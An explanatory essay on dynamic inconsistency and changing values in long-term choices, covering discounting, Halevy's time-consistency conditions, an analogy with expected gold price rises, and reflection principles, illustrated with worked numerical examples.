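# Trading on values that will change: dynamic inconsistency and long-horizon choices

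## Changing preferences and dynamic inconsistency

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and preferences should choose. Its standard models hold those preferences constant. But people's preferences change, and many of their choices, such as a pension, a career, or a long training, have their main results years later, when the person who chose may want something else. Dynamic inconsistency is one form of this problem. It occurs when an agent's later self ranks the remaining options differently from the present self, despite having learned nothing relevant. The two "selves" are the same agent at two times, each with the preferences held then, and the term implies no theory of personal identity.

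Economists have mostly approached the subject through saving and impatience, and philosophers through changes in what a person cares about. Both describe preferences with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes to represent what an agent prefers and how strongly. As Pettigrew (2018) explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, doubling every number and adding one changes nothing the function represents, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature. Only the order of the outcomes and the relative size of the gaps between them have meaning.

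The online forum post *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function* describes a trade that shows how changing preferences can cause problems. The agent gives up 50 units of utility today and receives 1 unit on every later day, indefinitely. The writer would accept the trade, but worries that tomorrow's utility function may put no value on the daily benefit, or even count it as a harm.

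After n days, the agent is n − 50 units ahead as measured by today's utility function. The trade breaks even on the fiftieth day, and the gain then grows without limit.

Now count each day's benefit only as the agent values it on that day. Suppose that every day brings the same small chance that the agent stops caring about the benefit for good, and let q be the chance that the old valuation survives the day. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so the benefit on day n has an expected worth of qⁿ. The whole stream comes to

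q + q² + q³ + … = q/(1 − q).

The trade is worthwhile only if this exceeds 50, which requires q to exceed 50/51, meaning the daily chance of a change must stay below about 2%. At 1% a day, the stream is worth 99 and the agent gains 49 units. At 5%, it is worth 19 and the agent loses 31.

The trade is worse if the benefit turns into a lasting nuisance than if its value only drops to zero. If we value each day by the preferences held that day, any constant chance of such a change, however small, makes the trade a bad one, because the change eventually happens and endless bad days follow.

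Both sums contain the same payments on the same dates, but one values every payment by the agent's preferences today, and the other values each payment by the agent's preferences on the day it arrives. Expected utility theory does not determine which sum to use, because it starts from a single utility function and the agent in the example has, or may come to have, several. The post compares the situation to buying gold when one expects its price to rise.

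### Four changes that look alike

One has to know whether valuations have changed before asking whose valuation should count. People often say their values have changed when something else has happened, and the difference affects what they should do.

Sometimes a person's preference changes only because they have learned a fact. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, give the example of a university applicant. Getting a place has a utility of 20 and being rejected has a utility of −10, both including the effort of applying, while not applying has a utility of 0. If the chance of a place is 40%, applying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, so the applicant prefers to apply. If the applicant then learns that the chance is only 30%, the expected utility falls to −1 and the applicant does not apply, although a place is worth as much as before. The preference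 for applying was a derived preference, meaning that it depended on other preferences together with beliefs, so it changed when the applicant's beliefs changed.

If the chance stays at 40% but the applicant loses interest in university life, so that a place is worth only 12, applying is worth 0.4 × 12 − 6 = −1.2. The applicant stays at home again, so the two applicants look the same from outside, but this one has heard no news and has instead changed a final preference. A final preference is a preference for something for its own sake, and new facts alone would not change it.

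News can still change a final preference without giving a reason to change it. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who receives a letter about a death in the family and loses the taste for company. The death is no argument against parties, but the shock of it changes what the person wants. The test for a merely derived change is therefore whether the news gives the person a reason to revise the old preference, not just whether the change followed news.

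A second source of confusion is that a person can want the same thing throughout while different goods provide it at different times. In Pettigrew's example, a friend offers on Monday to deliver a tub of ice cream on Friday and asks which flavour you want. You like lemon sorbet best at the start of the week and dark chocolate best at the end. You should order the chocolate, because you value the pleasure of eating equally on both days and only the flavour that gives it to you changes. In another of his examples, Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension scheme this month and receive a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but will probably hate it then. If he wants it for enjoyment, he should keep his £50. Neither case then involves dynamic inconsistency, because the earlier and later selves agree on what to choose.

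The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker applied this analysis of apparent changes in values broadly in 1977, when they tried to explain addiction and the effects of advertising while holding tastes stable. Pettigrew accepts the analysis for ice cream and theme parks but rejects it as a general account. To cover careers and causes, the constant wish has to become something like a wish to get whatever one approves of at the time. A person with only that wish would have reason to accept any change of values, however drastic, that left them better satisfied afterwards. That seems to make such changes too easy to accept, because it gives almost no weight to what the person values now.

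Preferences change in a different way when a benefit becomes immediate. Someone decides on Sunday to get up at six on Monday, then turns off the alarm when it rings. They have learned nothing overnight, and they may value sleep relative to work as much as before. But they give the extra hour in bed more weight because it is now available at once. This extra weight on immediate benefits is called present bias. A telltale sign is that the same person, asked while still in bed, wants the alarm set for six the following Monday.

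A person's final preferences may also change. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando's pension scheme has an option to send a tenth of each payment to effective charities once he retires. He has to choose now, and if he joins, he can never withdraw. He would like to join because he cares about giving and wants the money to be well used, but he knows that by the time he retires he will prefer his children to have it.

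Suppose that Fernando's values themselves change, so that he comes to care more about his children and less about charity. He expects no news about the charities or his children's needs that would explain the shift. Nor does it depend on how soon the payments are due, since on the day he retires he will want his children to have the payments due in fifteen years as well as those due next month. He also doesn't have one constant desire, like the desire for a pleasant dessert, that giving to charity satisfies at forty and giving to his children satisfies at seventy. The change will happen whatever he does about the scheme. As Pettigrew notes, Fernando has no control over his future values but some control over the world in which he will hold them. This makes his case simpler than a choice of career, where the job itself may change the person who takes it.

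The scheme offers Fernando a commitment, an arrangement made now that removes or penalises options a later self would otherwise have. Signing puts his present self's preference ahead of that of his later self, who will live on the pension, and declining does the reverse.

### Discount functions and a worked reversal

The discount function is the main tool for treating inconsistency that comes from nearness exactly. It gives the weights an agent assigns at one time to benefits at each later time. Pettigrew defines these weights by indifference. If on Monday I am indifferent between one block of chocolate that day and two blocks on Tuesday, then on Monday I give Tuesday a weight of one half. The present always has a weight of 1, and later dates usually have less.

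Under exponential discounting, every further day of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor δ. The weights for today, tomorrow, the day after and so on run

1, δ, δ², δ³, …

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting adds one more factor, β, smaller than 1, which applies to everything that is not available now:

1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

Delaying a reward from today to tomorrow multiplies its present value by βδ, and each further day of delay multiplies it by δ alone. The factor β is the simplest way to model present bias.

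An agent with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 halves the value of any reward that is not immediate and applies no other discount. Suppose it can have 10 units on day 30 or 15 units on day 31. On day 0 both rewards are in the future, so the agent values them at 5 and 7.5 and prefers to wait for the 15. It still prefers to wait on day 29. On day 30 the smaller reward is immediate and worth the full 10, while the larger is still worth 7.5, so the agent takes the 10. Its preference has reversed even though the amounts and dates are the same and it has learned nothing new. The agent would have kept to its plan only if the later reward had exceeded 20. An agent that foresees this reversal faces the planning problem that the economist Robert Strotz posed in the 1950s.

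Impatience alone does not cause the reversal. An exponential discounter with δ = 1/2 halves the weight of a benefit for every day of delay. This agent is so impatient that, on day 0, a benefit due in thirty days has less than a billionth of its full weight. But a unit on day 31 always has half the weight of a unit on day 30, so 15 units on day 31 are always worth as much to the agent as 7.5 units on day 30. The agent therefore prefers 10 units on day 30, whether it chooses on day 0 or day 30. A more patient exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 compares 13.5 with 10 and prefers to wait on both days.

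An agent can give later benefits less weight without having a preference about timing. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, points out that a voucher for dinner in a year's time is worth less than dinner tonight partly because the restaurant may close, or one's tastes may change, before then. He keeps the term "pure time bias" for preferences that respond to the timing itself. The qⁿ in the 50-for-1 trade reflects uncertainty about what tomorrow's self will want. Although it has exactly the form of exponential discounting, with q in place of δ, the agent who uses it may be perfectly patient.

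Uncertainty cannot explain everything, though. Pettigrew considers someone who would rather have one block of chocolate today than two in a week. If the only reason were the risk of dying first, this person would have to think they had about a 50% chance of dying within the week.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

In the worked example of a reversal, the agent compared the same two rewards on two different days. Much of the evidence for present bias comes instead from asking people on a single day about rewards soon and rewards far off. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, shows what one has to assume to infer from those answers whether people would reverse their choice on a later day. He separates three conditions on an agent's preferences between dated payments.

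- **Stationarity.** On any one day, the ranking of two payments depends on their amounts and on the gap between their dates, and not on how far off they both are. An agent who today prefers 15 units on day 31 to 10 on day 30 must today also prefer 15 tomorrow to 10 now.
- **Time invariance.** The ranking depends only on how far off the payments are from the day of judgement, and not on the calendar. An agent who on day 0 takes 10 now over 15 tomorrow must do the same when the same offer comes on day 30.
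- **Time consistency.** The ranking of two payments on fixed dates stays the same as the day of judgement moves. An agent who on day 0 prefers 15 on day 31 to 10 on day 30 must still prefer it on day 30.

Pettigrew uses "Stationarity" for what Halevy calls time invariance, and "Delay Consistency" for what Halevy calls stationarity. The names below are Halevy's.

Any two of the conditions imply the third. The proof is short, and it is nearly evident once each condition is read as a statement about which dates can change without changing the ranking of the two payments. Under stationarity, both payments can move by the same number of days while the date of judgement stays fixed; under time consistency, the date of judgement can move while the payments stay fixed; and under time invariance, the payments and the date of judgement can all move by the same number of days.

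On day 0, an agent ranks payments due on days 30 and 31. If time invariance holds, the agent will rank the same amounts the same way on day 30 when they are due on days 60 and 61. If stationarity also holds, the ranking made on day 30 stays the same when the payments are moved up to days 30 and 31. The agent therefore ranks the original payments the same way on day 30 as on day 0, which is time consistency.

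The other two proofs use the same moves. To prove time invariance, we use time consistency to shift the day of judgement from 0 to 30, then stationarity to shift the payments thirty days later. The judgement and the payments have now moved together, as time invariance requires. To prove stationarity, we start with a judgement on day 0 about payments on days 0 and 1. We use time invariance to shift both the judgement and the payments thirty days later, then time consistency to return the day of judgement to 0. Only the payments have moved, as stationarity requires.

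It follows that no agent can satisfy exactly two of the conditions. Four agents show the remaining possibilities that matter here.

| Agent | Stationarity | Time invariance | Time consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounter with one constant δ | yes | yes | yes |
| Present-biased agent (β = 1/2) | no | yes | no |
| Fernando | yes | no | no |
| Agent with uneven weights on calendar dates | no | no | yes |

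The present-biased agent treats "now" in the same special way every day, so time invariance holds. Stationarity fails, because on day 0 the agent would wait for the larger of two distant rewards but not for the larger of two near ones. When time invariance holds and stationarity fails, consistency must fail too. Halevy observes that most earlier studies took this step without stating it, and his own experiments give reason to doubt that people's preferences are time-invariant.

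Fernando is inconsistent for the opposite reason. Halevy's conditions concern sums of money, but one can also apply them to dated gifts. Today Fernando would send a payment to charity rather than to his children, whether it falls due next year or in thirty years. At retirement he will favour the children, again whatever the date. His preferences on any given day are stationary, but they break time invariance because his choice depends on when he makes it. A careful interviewer could detect the present-biased agent's inconsistency in a single afternoon by comparing his answers about near and distant rewards. Fernando's present preferences between gifts do not reveal the coming change, so his inconsistency shows only in what he will want later, or in what he now predicts he will want.

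Discount rates can change in the same way. Suppose an exponential discounter will choose next month between 10 units immediately and 15 units a day later. The agent's daily discount factor is δ = 0.9 this month and δ = 0.6 next month. This month, the agent values the 15 units as much as 13.5 a day earlier, and so plans to wait. Next month, they are worth only 9 to the agent, who takes the 10 instead. The agent abandons the plan even though the discounting is exponential in both months. Pettigrew proves that stationarity is equivalent to exponential discounting on each date, possibly at different rates on different dates. Stationarity guarantees a single lifelong rate, and therefore consistency, only when combined with time invariance.

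The agent in the last row of the table is the most surprising, since textbooks often present exponential discounting as the only consistent kind. This agent gives each calendar date a fixed weight and never changes the weights. Suppose day 30 has a weight of 2, perhaps because it is a birthday, and every other day has a weight of 1. On day 0, the agent values 10 units on day 30 at 20 and 15 units on day 31 at 15, so it prefers the 10 units. On day 30 the values are the same, so the agent still prefers the 10 units.

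Someone who met this agent only on day 30 would suspect present bias, because every later day counts exactly half as much as that day, as it does for the present-biased agent in the worked reversal. But this agent had already chosen the 10 before day 30, so it doesn't reverse its plan. If w(d) is the weight of date d, the agent always compares the amounts multiplied by w(30) and w(31), whatever day it makes the comparison. Its choices are therefore time consistent for any pattern of weights, though they are stationary only if the weights follow an exponential curve.

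The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz draws the same lesson from preferences about wine on day 10. These preferences violate stationarity, yet the earlier and later selves agree about whether wine on day 10 is better than none. He finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity. The point has practical use for groups. Millner and Heal (2018) argue that a society can choose consistently over time if its preferences aren't also required to be time-invariant.

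Consistency of this sort does not guarantee that a preference is reasonable. Podgorski's Garfield hates pain on Mondays, though it hurts no more than on other days. He would rather have an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday than with anaesthetic next Monday, and he is relieved to learn that a forgotten childhood accident happened on a Tuesday. His preference is about the days themselves and does not change as they pass from future to past, so his later selves do not disagree with his earlier ones. If something is wrong with Garfield, it is that he has no reason to care about Mondays. That criticism concerns the grounds of his preference and cannot be proved by pointing to a disagreement between selves.

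Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent must satisfy time invariance. Arif Ahmed thinks she must, and asks why the date should affect how much a person now cares about her own future. Pettigrew replies that a date may stand in for something that does matter. In his example, Alice has little to carry over into the next morning on an ordinary day in March, but a great deal on the day her first child is born. She may reasonably feel closer to her next-day self on the day of the birth, and discount that self's pleasures less, without thinking that the date itself matters.

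## Is an expected change of values like an expected change of price?

The comparison with gold in *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function* takes up a single sentence. Spelled out, it is an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. An expected rise in the price of gold is a reason to buy gold now.
2. An expected rise in how much I will value something is like an expected rise in price, in the respects that matter.
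3. So I should make long-term trades by the values I expect to have later.

Someone who accepts the conclusion will turn down the 50-for-1 trade if they expect to stop caring about the daily benefit. They will also accept some trades that look bad today, because they will approve of those trades once their values change.

### When an expected rise is a reason to buy

Suppose gold costs £1,000 an ounce, storage is free, I can borrow at 5% a year, and I expect gold to cost £1,100 in a year. I borrow £1,000, buy an ounce, sell it a year later for an expected £1,100 and repay £1,050, for an expected profit of £50. If I expected a price of £1,030 instead, the same trade would lose £20 on average, even though I expected the price to rise. An expected rise is therefore a reason to buy only if it exceeds the interest on the loan.

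Other traders can do the same calculation. *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) quotes the economist Paul Cootner's observation that if enough buyers think a price is too low, their buying forces it up. In the example, they keep buying until gold costs about £1,048, because a rise from there to £1,100 is a return of only 5%. People still expect the price to rise, but no faster than a debt grows.

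Samuelson (1965, reprinted 2015), in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. For example, a futures contract fixes a price today for delivery on a later date. The theorem assumes that each day's futures price equals the expected market price at delivery, given what traders know that day. It follows that nobody can expect the futures price itself to rise or fall.

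Say that gold will cost either £1,200 or £1,000 at delivery, with equal chances, so that the futures price today is £1,100. Next month a report will either raise the chance of the higher price to 80% or lower it to 20%, and both reports are equally likely. The futures price will jump to £1,160 or drop to £1,040. It is certain to move, yet the average of the two new prices is £1,100 again. In symbols, if F is the futures price, S the price at delivery, and E the expectation on the day in the subscript,

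Eₜ(Fₜ₊₁) = Eₜ(Eₜ₊₁(S)) = Eₜ(S) = Fₜ.

The middle step holds because what I expect today must be the average of what I might expect tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. Samuelson then extends the result to prices that rise by a constant average percentage, to allow for the return investors require.

The theorem depends on its assumption about how traders set prices. Merton (1985), in *On the Current State of the Stock Market Rationality Hypothesis*, recalls Samuelson's warning that deduction from axioms cannot show whether real markets behave this way. Fama lists three conditions that would together be enough for prices to reflect all available information: trading costs nothing, information is free, and everyone agrees on what it implies. No real market meets these conditions, but he adds that prices can still come close to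 reflecting all available information.

Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, explain that some predictable gains must survive, because nobody would pay for the research that finds them if competition removed them all. *A Simple Counter Example to the Random Walk Theory* argues that speculators can remove predictable falls as easily as predictable rises only if they can sell borrowed shares as readily as they can buy, and the rules of the New York Stock Exchange made such sales costly. Predictable changes may also survive over the long periods that matter to someone choosing a pension or a career. Sims (1980), in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices*, shows that prices in a competitive market should be close to unpredictable over short intervals, but that this approximation can break down over long ones.

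Still, few people find such gains. Merton describes Michael Jensen's study of 115 investment companies between 1945 and 1964, which found no significant sign of superior skill. After expenses, the funds trailed the study's benchmark by an average of 1.1% a year. Gold is a slightly awkward example, since Chinn and Coibion (2014) find that futures prices predict later prices less well for precious metals than for energy and farm goods. But even if the futures market forecasts gold prices poorly, a trader may not be able to forecast them better.

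The first premise is therefore true in a narrower form. An expected price rise is a reason to buy when it exceeds the return the market already offers and the buyer has grounds for expecting it that other traders have missed.

Rival traders won't compete away the opportunity in an expected change of values, as they would with gold, because there is nothing for them to trade. Suppose Nadia is thirty and bored by gardening, but expects to love it by the time she is fifty. Her lack of rivals, and the fact that she may know this better than anyone else, make her position look more promising than a gold trader's, but only she will have the new valuation, and she cannot sell it.

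### Speculation and hedging

People buy gold ahead of time for two reasons, and the post's argument uses only one of them. Suppose a jeweller has promised a customer a ring at a fixed price and will need an ounce of gold next year. She signs a contract today to buy the gold then for £1,050, whether the market price turns out to be £1,300 or £900. She is hedging, or reducing her exposure to a price change whose direction she doesn't claim to know.

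A speculator with no use for gold might sign the same contract because he expects a price of £1,100. Before he signed, the price of gold made no difference to him. Once he has signed, he gains £250 if the price ends at £1,300 and loses £150 if it ends at £900. He takes on a risk in the hope of profit, whereas the jeweller signs to get rid of one. She may reasonably sign even if she expects to lose a little on the contract, as people do when they buy insurance.

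The argument from gold is a case for speculation, because it relies on a forecast of how someone's values will change. A person who can't tell whether they will want a city flat or a farm may have good reason to pay to keep both possible, but that is hedging, which doesn't require a forecast of which they will want. Fernando knows that he will come to prefer his children to charity, so he has no uncertainty of this kind to hedge against. If the argument is sound, he should act on the forecast and stay out of the charitable pension scheme.

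### What the buyer gets back

A trader can profit from gold without liking it. He buys it for £1,000 and later sells it for £1,100, and he values money on both dates. The rise in price benefits him because he can exchange the gold for something he wanted from the beginning.

Nadia gives up things she values at thirty and gets gardening in return. Nothing yet converts her later enthusiasm for it into anything she wants at thirty. Her preferences at thirty and at fifty do not by themselves fix how much a unit on one utility function is worth on the other, because the scale of each function is arbitrary. Suppose a weekend in the garden has a utility of 2 on her present function and 6 on her later one. Subtracting gives a gain of 4, but dividing the later function by ten turns the 6 into 0.6 and the gain into a loss of 1.4.

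If we use money as the common measure, we measure only what Nadia would give up at each time for a weekend in the garden. If she would pay £10 today and £30 at fifty, her valuation has tripled in pounds. But the £30 is what her later self would be willing to pay, and her present self receives none of it.

Even a rise in market price doesn't necessarily benefit an owner who keeps what they own. *The Price is Right?* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, discusses whether a house becomes worth more to the family living in it when all house prices rise. The family can't sell and move somewhere better, because the prices of better houses have risen too. Being able to borrow against the house is worth something, but on average less than the full increase in price. Nadia is in an even weaker position because she has no buyer or lender.

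If a rise in valuation were a profit, people would have reason to cause such rises, just as a trader who could push up the price of gold at will would make money by buying some first. *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function* applies this reasoning to tastes in the discussion below the post. The writer prefers science fiction to books about the American Civil War, but concludes that they should choose to acquire a taste for Civil War books and own those rather than keep their current taste and own only fantasy novels. Applied repeatedly, this reasoning recommends coming to want whatever is going to happen anyway. The writer finds that this would make life seem pointless, but has no argument against it. The conclusion depends on the premise that a higher valuation is a gain in itself.

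### Buying early or saving

Even if Nadia wants to provide for herself at fifty, that doesn't mean she should buy a spade now. Her change of taste won't affect the price of spades, so she can save the money and buy one when she wants it. At 3% interest, £100 grows to about £181 in twenty years, so buying a £100 spade now gains her nothing unless it will cost more than £181 by then. If she turns out to love sailing instead, the savings will still be useful. As a comment on the forum post points out, almost any future utility function will be better satisfied with more money.

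The case would be different if everyone's tastes changed together. If a whole generation took up gardening at fifty, land for gardens would become more expensive, and Nadia would have an ordinary reason to invest in it. But that reason would be just as good if she still hated gardening. It also depends, as with gold, on other buyers not having foreseen the change.

Buying early helps when the good will later be scarce, much more expensive, or impossible to get. In the blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, Pettigrew imagines a Disney water park with a twenty-year waiting list that costs £100 to join. His character loves water parks now but will no longer like them when his ticket arrives, and Pettigrew thinks he shouldn't join. Suppose instead that the character is indifferent now but will love water parks in twenty years. Saving the £100 won't get him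 in then, so he must join now or never go.

Training is often like this. The writer of the forum post was about to start a degree and was choosing between becoming a mathematics teacher and working on the safety of artificial intelligence. They were unsettled to read a warning in a paper that people who want to work on safety must begin training years before anyone urgently needs them. A fifty-year-old can use her savings to pay for lessons, but she can't buy two decades of practice or do what she could only have done at twenty. So choosing by present values may leave the later self without something that money can't replace.

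### The knives

Whether someone has any reason to provide for their later self's new wishes is a separate question. One commenter on the post tests it with an example in which he will break into the reader's house tonight and rewire the reader's brain, so that the reader becomes determined to commit mass murder. The question is then whether the reader should buy knives today.

The case meets every condition for buying early, since the change is certain and the knives will be harder to get tomorrow, when the reader will look deranged. The reader still has no reason to buy them for his future self, and he has strong reason to warn someone who can stop him. The commenter concludes that people choose based on what they care about now. That may include whether their future desires are satisfied, but this is "just one thing you care about" among others.

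The post's writer fairly objects that the example gets its force from the victims. They say they might well prepare for a change that harmed no one else. A defender of the gold argument could even say that the future murderer's wishes are a small reason to buy knives, vastly outweighed by the victims' lives. So the example doesn't prove that later values never count, but it does show that knowing we will have a value isn't enough to tell us whether to act on it. The gold argument uses no other information.

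Pettigrew's cases show the same thing without violence. A person with liberal views on immigration expects to drift to the right over twenty years, and can choose now the policy their country will have then. Pettigrew thinks they should choose the liberal policy, because they regard their future view as mistaken. In the water park case, he thinks only the later taste should count, since neither taste is mistaken and a visit is worthwhile only if one enjoys it at the time. In another case, someone must decide now whether to take a dream job abroad in twenty years, which would mean losing a friendship that will by then matter more to them than the job. He thinks both valuations count, and the later one counts for more the longer the person will live with it.

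The right choice in each case depends on what kind of value is changing and on what the person now thinks of the change. A gold trader doesn't have to judge a price change in this way, because a profit of £100 buys him the same things whether a war or a fashion for bracelets drove up the price.

### Three ways to repair the argument

The later valuation therefore matters to the present choice only if it is connected to what the agent cares about now. It may be evidence of what is valuable, the present self may care whether the later self is satisfied, or the later self may be able to give something in return. Any of these can change the advice, as a small example shows.

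Nadia's town has a twenty-year waiting list for allotments, and there is no other way to get a plot. Joining would lower her utility by 10 units, through fees and weekends of work. She now puts a value of 4 units on having a plot at age fifty, mostly for the exercise. On these figures, joining would leave her 6 units worse off, so she should decline. Her later utility function will give the plot a value of 30, but so far this makes no difference, because those are not units of her present function.

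**Evidence.** Suppose Nadia suspects that gardeners have noticed something valuable that she has missed. She thinks there is a 50% chance that her later love of gardening will come from discovering it, in which case the plot is worth 20 by her current standards. Otherwise it is worth 4, as she first thought. The plot's expected value is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 4 = 12, which gives her an expected gain of 2 units from joining, so she should join. Joining is worthwhile only if the chance of a discovery exceeds 37.5%.

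If Nadia learned that the enthusiasm would come from a pill, that chance would fall to nothing and she should decline again. The same is true of the reader with the rewired brain, because a burglar's surgery is no evidence that murder is worthwhile. When the forecast is good evidence, Nadia should raise her valuation now rather than wait until she is fifty, as the reflection principle requires. She then still chooses by her present values, but with better information.

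Now suppose that Nadia thinks of gardening as a mere taste, with nothing to discover, but wants her later self to be satisfied. She has to decide how much a unit of her later utility counts today. If she counts it as 0.3 of a present unit, the later 30 adds 9 to the original 4, and joining gains her 3 units. If she counts it as 0.1, the later 30 adds only 3, and she should decline. The break-even weight is 0.2.

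She can't work out this weight from the two utility functions, because it expresses both a choice of scale and a degree of concern. Philosophers disagree about how to set it.

An appeal to fairness between different times of life doesn't settle the matter. In *Should We Delay Gratification?*, Dorsey believes Henry Sidgwick's maxim that the future as such deserves neither less nor more regard than the present, but finds it especially hard to argue for. Even if the maxim is true, it implies only that Nadia shouldn't discount a benefit because it comes later. She still has to decide whether a plot she doesn't care about now is a benefit, and how large a benefit it is. She also can't safely add this sum to the one for evidence, because if she would discover only the pleasure of gardening, she would be counting that pleasure twice.

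**Exchange.** Finally, suppose that Nadia expects no discovery and gives no weight to her later self's satisfaction. She cares about the local food bank but expects to have lost interest in it by fifty. The allotment association lets new members accept a permanent condition that they keep the plot only if they give a third of each crop to the food bank. Nadia values those gifts at 8 units. Joining on these terms is worth 4 + 8 − 10 = 2 units to her, so she should join.

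This works only if her later self complies. At fifty she would rather keep the vegetables, and giving them away lowers her later utility function by 12 units. But the plot is worth 30 units to her, so she will give the vegetables away to keep it. If giving them away meant a loss of 35 units, she would give up the plot, and the food bank would get nothing.

A comment under the forum post describes a similar arrangement for an imaginary machine that values only paperclips and has been told that its values will change. The machine could put money in an account that it can open only after making a certain number of paperclips. Its later self will probably want money, whatever else it wants, so it will have a reason to make the paperclips.

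Of the three repairs, exchange is most like the gold trade. The gold trader relies on finding someone next year who will buy the gold with money, which he already wants. In Nadia's case, the buyer is her later self, who gets the plot in return for gifts to the food bank, which Nadia already wants.

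## When present values should already reflect later ones

Nadia valued the allotment more at thirty once she suspected that her later love of gardening would come from noticing something she had missed. If every change of values worked like this, people would never have to choose between their present and later values, because their present values would already reflect whatever they could learn from the later ones. Philosophers first worked out this idea for beliefs, where it is easier to state exactly.

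### Reflection for beliefs

A person's credence in a claim is how confident they are that it is true. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, which links a person's credences today to the ones they expect to have later. Schwarz, in *Desire Reflection*, writes it as

P₁(A | P₂(A) = x) = x,

where P₁ is today's credence, P₂ is tomorrow's, and the bar means "supposing that". Supposing that tomorrow I will be 70% confident of rain on Saturday, I should be 70% confident of it today. Usually I don't know what I will think tomorrow, so I have to take an average:

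P₁(A) = E₁(P₂(A)).

In an example of Pettigrew's, I am sure that tomorrow I will be either 60% or 70% confident of rain on Saturday, and I think the two are equally likely. So I should be 65% confident now.

To see why, suppose I am waiting for a weather forecast, and imagine a hundred Saturdays like the coming one. Fifty have a wet forecast, and it rains on 35 of those. The other fifty have a dry forecast, and it rains on 30 of those. It rains on 65 of the hundred, so my credence in rain should now be 65%. The forecast will tell me which group the coming Saturday is in, and my credence will rise to 70% or fall to 60%. These changes are equally likely, so the expected change is zero. If I expected the forecast to raise my credence on average, I would have miscounted the rainy Saturdays. Samuelson's proof about futures prices relies on the same averaging.

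The principle doesn't apply to claims that may be true on one date and false on another, and claims about tastes can be of this kind. A reader's comment under Schwarz's post describes a runner who faces high hurdles today and low ones tomorrow. Tomorrow the runner will rightly believe that the hurdles on the track are easy to clear, but that is no reason to believe it today. Schwarz agrees that the principle makes no sense for such claims. "I enjoy gardening" can be false of Nadia at thirty and true of her at fifty without either self being wrong, so reflection doesn't require her to start enjoying it early.

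### Values as estimates

Reflection would apply to values too if values were themselves a kind of belief. Pettigrew describes a view of this sort, which he calls the One True Utility Solution, and notes that the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood defends something like it. On this view there is one correct utility function, but people are uncertain what it is. What someone wants at a given time is their best estimate of what is worth wanting. If OU stands for a candidate for the correct function, then

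U(outcome) = Σ P(OU is correct) × OU(outcome),

where the sum runs over all the candidates.

Pettigrew's character Blandine wanted for years to play in a band and now cares only about studying particle physics. Most people would say that her values have changed, but on the objective-value view, she has changed her mind about how worthwhile music and physics are. On this view, a change in a final preference is a change in belief about value rather than about ordinary facts.

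Pettigrew proves that such a person's evaluations obey a reflection principle of their own. Let V(a) be the expected utility of option a by today's credences, and Vᵢ(a) its expected utility by the credences of one possible later self, Pᵢ. Then

V(a) = Σ P(Pᵢ will be my credences) × Vᵢ(a).

An option's value to the agent today equals the value the agent expects to assign it later. (All the credences are those the agent has on the supposition that it takes the option.) This theorem assumes that the agent's credences satisfy reflection, including its credences about which utility function is correct. It also assumes what Pettigrew calls independence, which means that the state of the world has no bearing on which utility function is correct. For example, whether it rains on Saturday is not evidence about whether health matters more than education.

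The proof rearranges the sum that gives today's evaluation, which has one term for each pair of a state and a candidate utility function. Each term is the product of the credence in the state, the credence in the candidate, and the utility that the candidate gives to the option in that state. Independence lets us replace the two credences with a single credence in the pair. Reflection makes that credence the average of the possible later selves' credences in the same pair, weighted by the chance of becoming each self. Grouping the terms by later self then gives the sum of the later selves' evaluations, each multiplied by the chance of becoming that self. This last step also requires each later self to treat states and values as independent.

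Effie, another of Pettigrew's characters, is twenty and deciding whether to join the army. She has no strong preference now. But she has seen how people's values develop in their twenties, and she expects that by thirty she will value a military career either very highly or hardly at all. She thinks the two are equally likely and that enlisting will not affect which one happens.

Either of two utility functions might be correct. One assigns a soldier's life a value of 9 and the other assigns it 1, while both assign civilian life 5. Effie now has a credence of 0.5 in each. By thirty, she will have a credence of 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. If she comes to admire soldiering, she will value enlisting at 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2.

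| | Enlisting | Not enlisting |
|---|---|---|
| Effie at twenty | 5 | 5 |
| Effie at thirty, if she comes to admire soldiering | 8.2 | 5 |
| Effie at thirty, if she comes to disapprove of it | 1.8 | 5 |

The average of 8.2 and 1.8 is 5, so Effie gets the same answer whether she uses her present evaluation or the one she expects to have. Pettigrew's 2018 manuscript lists 1.8 and 8.2 as the later values of not enlisting. That must be a slip, because civilian life has a value of 5 under both candidates. The slip doesn't affect the averages.

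Now suppose Effie thinks there is a 75% chance she will come to admire soldiering. Reflection requires her present credence in the candidate that favours it to be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Enlisting is worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6 to her today, which is also the average of 8.2 and 1.8 weighted by the new odds. She should want to enlist at twenty, because she now thinks a soldier's life is probably the better one.

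The gold argument doesn't apply to an agent like Effie, because she can't expect her valuations to move in a particular direction, though they may move a long way, as gold futures do. As soon as she expects a valuation to rise, she has to raise it now, and she then no longer expects a rise. Someone who still expects their values to drift in a known direction either hasn't thought the matter through or doubts that the later values will be a better guide.

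### Distorted judgement

Such doubts can be reasonable. In Pettigrew's example, I have just eaten magic mushrooms, and I know from experience that in ten minutes I will be almost certain that I am floating in outer space. Unrestricted Reflection would require me to be almost certain of it now. Van Fraassen (1995) says that most of his critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disturb his mind. In *Reflections on reflection*, Green and Hitchcock (1994) argue that the principle is less counterintuitive than it looks, and that how much force such counterexamples have against it, properly interpreted, is still an open question.

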